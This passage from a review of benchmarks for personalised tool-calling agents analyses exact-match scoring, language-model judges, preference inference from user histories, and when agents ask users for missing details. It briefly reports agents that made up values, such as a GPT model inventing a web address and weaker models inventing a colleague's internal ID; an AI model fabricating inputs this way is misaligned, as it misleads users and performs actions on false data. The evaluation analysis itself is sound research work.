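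The severity rates also seem to omit many mismatches. Every model failed exact matching on more than half of the tasks, but for four of the seven models, slight and major deviations add up to only 31% to 36%. If these rates are shares of all tasks, many mismatches were neither slight nor major deviations. Some may have been acceptable alternatives.

Yin and colleagues also argue that different users need different calls. They compared reference sequences for different profiles with the same set of tools and found that 99% were unique. On average, two sequences differed by 98% when arguments were included and by 73% when only the sequence of tools counted. They take this as evidence that the profiles shape the decisions, which would make an exact match a good sign that the agent has understood the user.

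However, they report no second run for the same user, so we don't know how much the calls vary between reruns. That variation could be large in sequences with free-text arguments. If reruns for the same user differed by 90%, the profiles would account for only about eight of the 98 points. The comparison also seems to hold the tools constant but not the request, because a simulated user writes requests to suit each profile. Two users' calls may therefore differ because they asked for different things.

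A case study by Yin and colleagues shows that a call can fail exact match for reasons unrelated to the user's taste. The owner of a home-decor business asks for the author and publication date of a news article mentioned earlier in the conversation, but does not have its web address. In the reference solution, the agent first searches for the article and then looks up its details. GPT skipped the search and made up an address. Yin and colleagues treat this as a failure of personalised decision-making, partly because the user prefers well-grounded evidence. But making up the address would be wrong for any user. The agent needed the conversation history to identify the article, and its mistake came after that step.

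The simplest way to divide the gap would be to review a sample of the answers that passed the relaxed test but failed the exact one. Suppose reviewers who could see the profile checked 100 such answers from GPT-5.4 and found that 40 suited the user. Acceptable alternatives would then account for about 14 points of the model's 36-point gap, and counting them as correct would raise its score for personalised decisions from 32% to about 46%.

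### Accepting more than one answer

Ordinary tool-calling tests have the same problem. *Forethought* (2026), a paper on verifiable reasoning, describes correct answers that an exact-match scorer rejected. In one, the agent posted the right message but also made a harmless status check. In another, it retrieved all of a user's support tickets, while the reference fetched only the one it needed. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains models to use tools, notes that independent look-ups can run in any order and that the limit on the number of results may vary. Its training reward therefore combines a match with the reference sequence, a comparison of the final database state, and a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences.

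One remedy is to list several valid routes in the reference, as *AuditKIT* allows. Another is to score effects. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use live tool servers, breaks each task into checkpoints and accepts any tool from a set of interchangeable ones at each checkpoint. About 15.5% of its 4,651 tool checkpoints accept two or more tools, and some accept up to twelve.

A personalisation test cannot reuse these sets unchanged, because a user may not accept every tool that does the task. Two shopping apps may both deliver toner, for example, but the user may strongly prefer one. The database could also look equally correct after a business-class booking and an economy one, whichever the user wanted. A designer would need a separate set of acceptable calls for each user and situation, and would have to judge what the user would accept in each case.

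Writing requirements is often easier than listing every acceptable call. For the food order, the scorer could accept any Western meal that costs 20 to 30 yuan and isn't spicy. It could also check for forbidden choices, as *DynamicMCPBench* does for forbidden actions, to catch additions the user would not want. The designer still has to decide whether a meal just outside the price range, at 19 yuan, is wrong.

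### Grading by a language model

A language model can judge such borderline cases without a complete list of acceptable calls. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity*, the 2025 paper that introduced ETAPP, uses GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 5 for procedure, personalisation and proactivity. ETAPP pairs each of 50 instructions with each of 16 users, which gives 800 test cases.

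To make the scores more reliable, people wrote key points for each instruction, about three for personalisation and three for proactivity. For example, when the user asks for commonly used fruit and vegetables, the agent should consider the user's diet when it searches for products, and also their occupation and budget. GPT-4o rates each key point 0 (not satisfied), 1 (partly satisfied) or 2 (satisfied), then gives an overall score for each of the three qualities.

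The personalisation key points in this example cover what the agent takes into account but do not specify the right products. An agent could mention the user's Mediterranean diet and then search for the same apples and bananas it would suggest to anyone, and GPT-4o would have to detect this when scoring the call.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores for 96 answers. They calculated the average difference and the limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below that average. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits.

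| Human score minus GPT-4o score | Without key points | With key points |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, average | −0.49 | 0.17 |
| Personalisation, limits | −2.94 to 1.96 | −2.11 to 2.44 |
| Proactivity, average | −1.54 | 0.01 |
| Proactivity, limits | −3.79 to 0.70 | −1.88 to 1.90 |
| Procedure, average | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Procedure, limits | −1.93 to 2.12 | −1.55 to 2.40 |

Without key points, GPT-4o scored personalisation half a point too high on average. Key points removed most of this bias but barely reduced the spread of differences from human scores, so a single score could still be more than two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. The paper's most favourable figure, 89.6% of scores within one point of the human score, applies only to proactivity. For procedure, the average difference grew when the judge had key points, perhaps because it scored all three qualities together.

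Random errors of this size matter less when scores are averaged. The limits for personalisation imply a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, which would fall to 0.04 for an average over 800 independent cases. The cases are not fully independent, because they share 50 instructions, but ETAPP's averages are still much more reliable than its verdicts on individual answers. Averaging cannot remove a bias towards one model's style, though, and the validation could not have detected such a bias because all 96 answers came from GPT-4o. Tracing why a particular call failed still depends on the less reliable individual verdicts.

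A judge also needs the right information about the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), which tests dialogue and not tool calls, a judge without the user's profile preferred the answer written without personal information in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge saw the true profile, this fell to 54.8%, although the answers were the same. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so this share of the effect depended on giving the judge the right user's profile. *iPrefBench* gives its judge the profile and the details of the request, and instructs it to assess preferences only against these and not its own assumptions.

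Even with the same requirements, different judges can give very different scores. Song and colleagues had three models grade the same set of outputs. GPT-5.1 scored 59.8 out of 100 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, 71.1 with Qwen3-30B and 76.7 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-4B graded the outputs five times, GPT-5.1's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.11. Scores this consistent can still be wrong, and the study did not compare the judges with human graders.

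The choice of judge also affected some conclusions. Song and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with a standard retrieval method and as the model behind the agent program Claude Code. Two judges scored the Claude Code version more than seven points lower than the retrieval version, and the third scored it about three points higher.

The judges agreed much more closely about tool calls than about writing. Their scores for GPT-5.1 ranged over 26 points on writing and design tasks, where the agent produces free text, but only seven points on daily consumption tasks, such as ordering food or booking tickets, where it fills in parameters. The tasks differ in other ways too, but judges have less room to disagree about whether a price is under 30 yuan than about whether an essay has the right tone.

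## Preferences that must be inferred from past behaviour

An agent given a written preference only has to apply it, but if the preference is unwritten, the agent must first infer it from the user's past behaviour, and it can fail at either step. Suppose a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and now asks for a flight. The agent has to infer that the user is careful with money, and then apply that to the flight-class parameter.

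Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, write the two steps as

p̂ = ψ(S, A)

a\* = argmaxₐ π(a | q, p̂, F)

The agent first estimates the user's preference from past sessions and the tool calls made in them. It then picks the call that best fits the request, the estimated preference and the tool schemas. A language model often does both steps in one pass, so one cannot tell from a wrong call which step failed.

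### Three kinds of history

In February 2025, Xu and colleagues reported how well models inferred a favourite tool from PEToolBench's three kinds of history. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the best of the six existing models they tested, and for a small model they trained on the benchmark.

| History | GPT-4o, right tool | GPT-4o, right parameters | Trained model, right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
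| Preferred tools only | 53.7% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Liked and disliked tools | 45.7% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Tastes that change over time | 33.6% | 81.8% | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's tool accuracy falls with each row down the table, while its parameter accuracy stays near 80%. Competing tools in PEToolBench accept the same inputs, so an agent can choose the wrong tool and still fill in the parameters correctly. If Xu and colleagues scored the parameters in every case, as their definition implies, GPT-4o did so in at least 48% of the cases with changing tastes (81.8% parameter accuracy minus 33.6% tool accuracy). Its main difficulty in those cases was choosing the tool.

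The trained model did best on the histories on which GPT-4o did worst. Those histories therefore contained enough evidence to identify the user's favourite most of the time, at least for a model that had learned to give later choices more weight. The trained model may also have learned quirks of the model-written histories that would not help with real users.

### A preference that affects several tools

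PEToolBench hides a preference for particular tools. Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling (MPT), hides preferences that affect the parameters of many tools. They accept a preference only if it meets three conditions:

- It affects more than one tool, as thrift affects both restaurants and flights.
- It varies between users, so no default value suits everyone.
- It lasts across a user's sessions.

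These conditions exclude parameters that define the task, such as a destination or date, and keep those that define how to carry it out, such as a price range. Five preferences qualified: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy saving at home, and doing things alone. The researchers reviewed 23 existing dialogue collections and used three of them to build 459 histories of about 15 sessions each. From these they made 4,695 test cases of three types, depending on how often the missing value appears in the history.

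| Type | Cases | Missing value in the history | Example for a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,375 | More than once | The user has booked economy several times |
| Induction | 1,944 | Once | The user has booked economy once and also picks cheap restaurants |
| Transfer | 1,376 | Never | The user picks cheap restaurants and compact cars, but no flight class is on record |

To check the links between parameter values and preferences, the researchers asked 19 people to sort 27 values into low cost, high cost or neither, and party sizes from one to four into solo use, group use or neither. The raters agreed with the researchers on 89.7% of the judgements about cost and 97.4% of those about party size. Agreement among the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.70 for cost and 0.88 for party size. Some raters pointed out that a party of two could be a couple, so the researchers left group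 use out of the benchmark. The study confirms that people see free entry as a sign of low cost, but it did not test whether they would infer a preference for economy class from a user's whole history.

About half of the requests come with the opening turns of a conversation, in which the user states some of the values, such as a flight's origin (London) and destination (Paris). For these requests, explicit F1 measures how well the agent copies the stated values, implicit F1 measures how well it fills in the omitted values that depend on the preference, and overall F1 covers both. The other requests are context-free, so every value the agent has to supply is implicit.

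The table shows average F1 (0 to 100) for context-free requests. The five models are GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three small open models, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

| What the model has | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Five retrieved utterances | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Notes from A-MEM, a memory system | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
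| Summary from PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

When models were given the full history, they did worse the less often the value appeared in it. When the request included a conversation, the same models averaged 46.7 on Transfer cases, because the overall score also credits stated values such as the cities.

A-MEM keeps linked notes on past conversations and retrieves the five most similar to the request. This retrieval helped in Recall and Induction, where the missing value is in the history, but not in Transfer. A request for a flight has little in common with a conversation about a restaurant, so a similarity search can easily miss the evidence that the user is thrifty.

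### Replacing the history with a summary

PREFINE, proposed by Yoon and colleagues, replaces the history with a short description of the user, averaging about 26 tokens. After each session, a language model suggests an updated description. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks whether the description is supported by the evidence so far, general enough, able to guide a future call, and consistent over time. If the description fails, the model revises it, up to five times. In one example, the checker accepts "prefers budget-friendly options" but rejects "prefers compact cars", which rests on one session and only repeats a parameter value.

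The check accounts for most of the gain. For three open models on context-free requests, the average score was 29.7 with the full history and 21.5 with unchecked descriptions. Five rounds of revision without a check lowered the score to 13.4, while the complete method reached 57.9. The descriptions also helped with seven tools that were not in the histories, such as one for ski passes. On these tools, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the open models, scored 66.7 with PREFINE, 66.0 with LangMem, another memory system, and 41.7 with the full history.

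The improvement on Transfer is less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on which model writes the descriptions. The average of 32.3 is for descriptions written by GPT-OSS-20B. With descriptions by Gemma 4 12B, the average works out at 19.8, and three of the five models did worse than with the full history. Models with a memory system, unlike those with the full history, were also prompted to include a value only with reasonable support. PREFINE and A-MEM share a prompt, so the comparison between them is fairer.

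Yoon and colleagues also checked the final descriptions by hand. In 380 of the 459 histories (82.8%), the description captured at least one of the user's labelled preferences. They classed the rest as contradictory. Context-free scores averaged 62.9 for the histories whose descriptions captured a preference and 52.1 for the contradictory ones. A description that contradicts the user's preferences should lower scores by more than that. Either many of the contradictory descriptions still contained something useful, or the models had another source of information. The shared prompt includes an instruction to use accumulated tool calls, but the published template has no separate place for them.

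### Conflicting and irrelevant evidence

A history can also contain choices that contradict the preference. In MPT, a thrifty user may have booked an expensive hotel, although supporting choices always outnumber competing ones. To rank cases by difficulty, Yoon and colleagues define an interference score:

I = (bC + gU) / (R + bC + gU)

R is the number of observations that support the preference, C the number that compete with it, and U the number that have nothing to do with it. The weights are b = 4 and g = 0.25. For a history with R = 6, C = 2 and U = 8, the score is

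I = (4 × 2 + 0.25 × 8) / (6 + 4 × 2 + 0.25 × 8) = 10/16 = 0.625.

Removing one competing observation would lower it to 0.5. Removing all eight unrelated observations would lower it only to 0.57, because one competing observation counts as much as sixteen unrelated ones.

The researchers chose these weights rather than deriving them. They later compared the weights with how strongly each kind of evidence was associated with the models' scores, and found a ratio of 3.9 to 0.245. They rightly treat this as a check after the fact. Only the ratio between the two weights affects how cases are ranked, and any ratio from 8:1 to 32:1 gives nearly the same order.

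Every method did worse on the 20% of cases with the most interference than on the 20% with the least. Even PREFINE, which did best, got few of the Transfer cases with competing evidence right. Its implicit F1 on these cases was 17.4, compared with 12.3 with the full history and 8.6 with A-MEM.

### Longer histories

More history gives an agent more evidence about the user, but also more to search through. In UserToolBench, where the agent has the user's history but not the profile, Yin and colleagues compared accuracy in the first, middle and last third of each user's interactions. Accuracy rose in later interactions for one model from 2026 and fell for another.

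| Model and score | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, exact | 52.1% | 40.9% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4, relaxed | 78.5% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, exact | 30.4% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, relaxed | 62.4% | 71.7% | 67.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of stable preferences as the history grows. For GPT-5.4, the relaxed score, which mainly measures whether the agent completed the task, fell almost as much as the exact score, so much of the decline looks like a general problem with long inputs or harder tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash's exact score rose by about 15 points and its relaxed score by only 5, as one would expect if the model were learning about the user. The tasks differ between the thirds, so neither trend measures the effect of length alone.

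Yin and colleagues also built a small preliminary test with ten users whose preferences change. The agent has to follow the latest preference that applies. GPT-5.4 got 30.1% of these tasks exactly right, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.9% and GLM-5 48.6%. These scores are 1 to 5 points below the same models' scores on the main benchmark, but the users and tasks differ, so the gap does not measure how much changing preferences lowers scores. The scores also don't show how often a model failed because it followed the old preference.

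### Preferences that change after a life event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer that a user's preference has changed. It uses written replies rather than tool calls, and has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later, the model must choose the reply that suits her now from five options. One option matches her old preference, so Li and colleagues can count how often a model picks it.

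Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept only questions that five other models, or earlier runs of the same models, had all answered wrongly without the full history.

On average, the models answered 25.1% of the questions correctly when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not, so a failure to update can explain only a small part of their errors. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Nearly all of this excess comes from the questions written by o3, one of the three models that wrote them. The rate was 38.2% on o3's questions, 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's.

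A follow-up with two newer models gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences, cut the history down to the relevant conversations, and then added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| History given | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

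Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. Stating the change did help, including on the questions written by Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that the models had failed to infer it. An irrelevant sentence in the same place did not affect GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini 4 Argon's gain may be unrelated to the stated change. GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong when it no longer had to infer anything.

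Searching the history did not help either. When Li and colleagues gave five models only ten turns instead of the full history, either picked by a search program or the most recent, accuracy fell in every case. A common keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1%. The conversation may not resemble the question, as when the user mentions a promotion and the question is about how they like to discuss ideas.

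### Counting past choices

If the preference is simply for one tool over another, a program can count how often each has worked. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* compares such programs with language models on 60 tools in ten domains. Fifty simulated users each make 500 requests, and after each choice the agent learns whether that choice was right. In one version, every user has a single favourite tool per domain. In the other, users have mixed habits, so the right tool for each ordinary request is drawn at random using probabilities specific to that user. The table shows accuracy on new requests with Qwen3-30B as the language model.

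| Method | Single favourite | Mixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a record | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| Language model with every tool's success record | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Program that picks the tool with the best record | 72.1% | 33.3% |
| Program that also tries little-used tools | 80.4% | 39.5% |
| The same program, with a language model checking for named tools | 84.3% | 46.2% |

The study sensibly concludes that a language model should not have to do the statistics, but the methods it compared did not all work from the same evidence. Each learned only from its own choices, so an agent that never tried the user's favourite tool could not find out about it. With GPT-5.2, the record in the prompt apparently pointed to the right favourite in only 67.5% of cases, and the model's accuracy was 64.8%, so it seems to have used most of the evidence it had. The program that also tries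 little-used tools identified the favourite in 99.9% of cases. In this test, the language model was weaker at gathering evidence than at interpreting it.

A record of past choices can also make a model less accurate. When the researchers rewrote the ordinary requests so that the description alone identified the right tool, Qwen3-30B chose correctly 93.4% of the time without a record and 74.4% with one.

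Programs that count past results also have trouble when users' tastes change. In one experiment, all the users' mixed habits changed halfway through. The program that picks the tool with the best record finished with 17.9% accuracy, compared with 33.5% when habits stayed the same. The combined method in the bottom row fell only from 45.6% to 41.6%, because its program tries other tools again once the old favourites start to fail.

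### When a history is enough to determine the answer

The users with mixed habits show that a wrong call is not always a failure of inference. Suppose someone plays music with one app 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%, with no pattern to it. An agent that knows these odds exactly can do no better than to open the first app every time, and it will be wrong in 40% of cases. An agent that copies the user's odds does worse, and is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is the average over all test cases of

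maxᵥ P(v | H, q),

the probability of the likeliest value v given the history H and the request q. A history is enough to make one answer correct when this probability is close to 1. If it is much lower, the benchmark will count some reasonable calls as errors.

MPT sets one reference answer for each case by taking the preference with more supporting choices, even if the margin is six to five, and using a fixed table to convert it into a value such as economy class. This makes the scoring consistent, but the answer may be wrong for someone who saves on restaurants to afford a better seat. The dialogues can't be used to estimate how common such people are, because the largest of the three collections does not identify its users. Yoon and colleagues had to assemble users from separate sessions that showed the same preference, so the users' consistency across tools comes partly from how they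 were assembled.

An agent that leaves the flight class blank because it has no evidence about flights will usually lose points in MPT. A blank is correct only when the history establishes no relevant preference, which is true of at most 117 of the 3,320 Induction and Transfer cases. F1 does not distinguish blanks from wrong values, so the low Transfer scores may partly reflect agents that were justifiably cautious and left values blank.

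Li and colleagues tested whether people can infer the answer. In 60 cases, three raters read about the life event and the user's earlier preference, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority picked the designated answer in 86.7% of cases, and all three picked it in 70% (42 cases). On those 42 cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply only 33.3% of the time with the full history, so ambiguous questions do not explain its low score. Gemini 4 Argon chose the right reply 76.2% of the time.

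But the raters had an easier task than the models. They read only the relevant conversation, and the preference had changed in all 60 cases, so assuming a change was always right. That assumption would usually be wrong in real life. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of the 470 events analysed. After a typical event, an agent with no other information should probably keep to the old preference or ask.

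UserToolBench gives agents credit for asking the user when the history cannot fill a gap in the request. On the 278 tasks with missing information, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 42.2%, although it ranked last among the general-purpose models on overall exact accuracy. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 19.5%. But the designers decided which gaps the history could fill. Asking several people to infer the missing value from each history, and letting them answer "can't tell", would be better. If they agree on a value, the benchmark can require it, and if most can't tell, it should accept a question.

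## Tests with simulated apps and users

Interactive tests place an agent in simulated apps, often with a simulated user who can reply, and let it work over many steps. The agent can ask questions in these tests, which a benchmark must allow if it is to give credit for asking.

One task in *iPrefBench*, a test of agents that operate phones, is to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The simulated restaurant app holds data on restaurants, free tables and past bookings. The agent taps and types, and sees the new screen after each action. It also has a log of the user's past activity, which shows the usual restaurant but not the time or number of guests for tomorrow's booking. The agent should therefore ask the simulated user, a language model with those details in its prompt.

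When the agent stops, a program or another language model checks the final state of the app, the trajectory (the full record of what the agent did) or both. The final state shows whether the right booking exists. Checking how the agent got there requires the trajectory, because an agent that correctly guesses a party of four leaves the same booking as one that asks the user.

### Personal accounts reached through tool calls

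Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, simulated 12 services tied to personal accounts, including Slack, Reddit, Instagram and Notion. Tests on real accounts would expose private data and be hard to repeat. The researchers therefore connected test accounts to the real services, made both valid and deliberately faulty calls, and recorded the responses. A language model then wrote programs that reproduce this behaviour. Each simulated tool is a function

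f: (C, x) → (C′, y)

where C is the data in the app, x the agent's call, C′ the data afterwards and y the response. If the agent creates a meeting, later calls can find it.

An inaccurate simulator could mislead a competent agent with a false error message. To check for this, Wang and colleagues replayed 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app. The simulator accepted or rejected 47 of them as the real service had, compared with 29 for a simulator based only on the documentation. They ran this check on only one of the 12 services.

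The 173 tasks leave out details that a person would not think to mention but that the agent can find in the apps. In one task, the user wants a colleague called Zhao to host a meeting. The meeting tool requires Zhao's internal ID, which the agent must look up from a phone number. Weaker models often entered the phone number as the ID or made up an ID. By the definitions used so far, this is a personalisation error, because the agent would presumably have succeeded if the request had included the ID. But the error is not evidence of how well the agent understands the user's tastes, since a user with different tastes would need the same ID.

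Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did best in the main test, passing 38.7% of the checkpoints in an average task. GPT-5 passed 37.0%. Claude scored above 0.8 on only 10.4% of tasks, and GPT-5 on only 6.9%. In a side experiment that gave models only the tools of the relevant services, the newer Qwen3.5-Plus reached 42.2% and GPT-5 reached 40.5%.

A language model marked the checkpoints, and people disagreed with it on 82 of 970, partly because it sometimes penalised agents for using a different tool that also worked. Tasks average between five and six checkpoints, so if the marking errors are independent, about two in five tasks contain at least one.

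*ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 2,413 scenarios, built around four fictional people whose personal data change with events in their lives. The tasks involve email, calendars, messages and contacts, according to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which used the benchmark to test agents with a limited number of steps. The scorer measures how closely a run matches a set of reference milestones, and that study counted a run as successful if it scored at least 0.8.

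With a pass threshold of 0.8, a run can pass without completing the personal part of a task. For example, if a task has six equally weighted milestones, a run that reaches five of them passes, even if the one it missed was the only one that depended on the user.

### Phones with a history and a user

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. It has 42 general tasks with explicit instructions, 86 personalised tasks with vague instructions, and 64 proactive tasks with no instructions, where the agent must decide whether to act, make a suggestion or do nothing. The four invented users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent has a log of the user's past actions but not the profile behind them, which is given only to GPT-4o, the model that plays the user.

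Rules check facts such as whether an order went through, and a language model grades matters such as whether a message has the right tone. The two grades combine into

S = λ S_rule + (1 − λ) S_LLM

where λ is 1 if rules alone can settle the task and smaller if more of it depends on the user's preferences. A task succeeds only if S is above 0.99. The table combines the published results for easy and hard tasks for the three best models, all from the first months of 2026.

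| Model | General tasks, success | Personalised tasks, success | Personalised tasks, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 44.2% | 0.79 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.6% | 30.2% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6% | 27.9% | 0.77 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that operating the phone is no longer the main difficulty. The results suggest this, but the general and personalised scores come from different tasks, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of personalisation alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average score but completed far fewer tasks under the strict threshold, so many of its failures were probably near misses.

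*iPrefBench*, published in October 2026, has 130 tasks in 26 iPhone apps, all for one invented user whose log contains 3,051 past events. Its designers labelled each missing detail as inferable if it follows from a clear pattern or an explicit fact in the log, or as ask-only if only the simulated user knows it. Reviewers checked the labels, and where the log gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, they revised the data until the pattern was clear. Where possible, they also chose ask-only values that differ from the app's default settings, so that an agent would rarely be right by accident.

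A language model judges each run on about five criteria. Some concern actions, such as whether the agent made a booking, and others concern personal details, such as whether it booked the right restaurant. The run succeeds only if it meets them all. The seven agents tested do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Actions right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details the agent asked about |
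|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% |

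Every agent did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones, and the last column suggests that this is because they seldom asked. But the last two columns are hard to reconcile. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of the ask-only details yet got 39.3% of them right. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure pools all the details while the second averages over tasks. The rest presumably comes from lucky guesses, defaults that happened to be correct, or criteria that an agent can meet without asking.

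### Choosing between asking and inferring

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how sure the agent is and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong value, and c the cost of being interrupted. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which restaurant the user means, and interrupting the user to check counts as a loss of 1. If the user can easily cancel a wrong booking, so that a mistake counts as a loss of 5, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5 and the agent should book. If the restaurant keeps a large deposit, so that a mistake counts as a loss of 30, the expected loss is 3 and the agent should check first.

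*iPrefBench* has no such weighing of costs. It scores questions by two measures:

Recall = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all ask-only details

Precision = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all its requests for information

Asking the user to confirm a detail the agent could have inferred lowers precision regardless of how much money is at stake, so an agent that is sensibly careful with deposits would score slightly worse than a reckless one. Together, the two measures still identify agents that never ask and agents that ask about everything.

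In another experiment, the designers told two agents to look for gaps and question the user before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. The share of ask-only details it got right rose from 41.5% to 82.0%, while its scores for actions and inferable details hardly changed. Since the tasks were the same, this is good evidence that its main problem with ask-only details had been failing to ask rather than failing to use the answers.

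Its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The published rates imply that, with the instruction, the agent asked about roughly 70 more of the approximately 116 details it could get only by asking. It also made roughly 115 more unnecessary requests, or nearly one more per task. The instruction made the agent ask more often without making it much better at judging when to ask.

Giving agents more of the log did not improve that judgement either. They asked fewer unnecessary questions, but Qwen 3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Agents responded more to a visible obstacle, asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the designers made the user's preferred option unavailable.

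*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests the same decision in 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. These involve no user history, so the agent cannot infer the missing details and has to ask. Each task has three to five gaps, which are missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing does not define "quick". Most gaps become apparent only as the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks with full access to the database, but only 11% with just the task description.

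The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague. If a question targets a gap, the agent receives the stored answer, and otherwise it receives a fixed message that the question is irrelevant. The benchmark combines recall R (the share of gaps the agent resolved) with precision P (the share of its questions that were relevant):

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

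The researchers also ran every task in an oracle condition, with all the missing information supplied. The table gives the results for three models on the database tasks, published in April 2026. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
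| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |

These models could do most of the tasks and failed because they did not obtain the information. On the software tasks the drop was at least as severe, and no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. But the models asked more often than the drop suggests, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts.

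Skill with tools is a poor guide to this kind of judgement. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on UserToolBench's missing-information tasks, at 42.2%, but scored 40.2% on its single-tool tasks, where Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 58.0%. Qwen 3.6 Plus fell to 19.5% when information was missing. GPT-5.4 still led it on those tasks under the relaxed score, by 65.1% to 40.8%, so the rigid scoring does not explain the result.

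Yin and colleagues give a single score for tasks where the agent should ask the user for missing information and tasks where it can find that information in the history, so the score does not show whether a model asks too much or too little. If asking were the right response in, say, 45% of these tasks, an agent that always asked without reading the history would beat GPT-5.4. Separate scores for the two kinds of task, as in *iPrefBench*, would show which mistake a model makes.

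### What a wrong value means when the agent cannot ask

PTBench's fixed answer format does not let the agent ask the user a question, so an agent that is unsure which shopping platform the user prefers has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, the score does not show whether it misread the user or recognised that the evidence was thin and had to guess. The same wrong value can therefore mean something different in a test with simulated users.

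| Evidence for the right value | Agent cannot ask | Agent can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as an address in the profile | It overlooked or misread the evidence | It overlooked or misread the evidence |
| Weak, such as two or three past purchases | It misjudged the evidence or guessed unluckily | It may have been too confident to ask |
| None | The test demanded a guess | It guessed when it should have asked |

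Forbidding questions makes the test simpler and does little harm where the evidence is clear, because an agent has no good reason to ask for an address it already has. But many of PTBench's inferred preferences probably belong in the middle row, where a benchmark that forbids questions can at best measure which agent guesses better.

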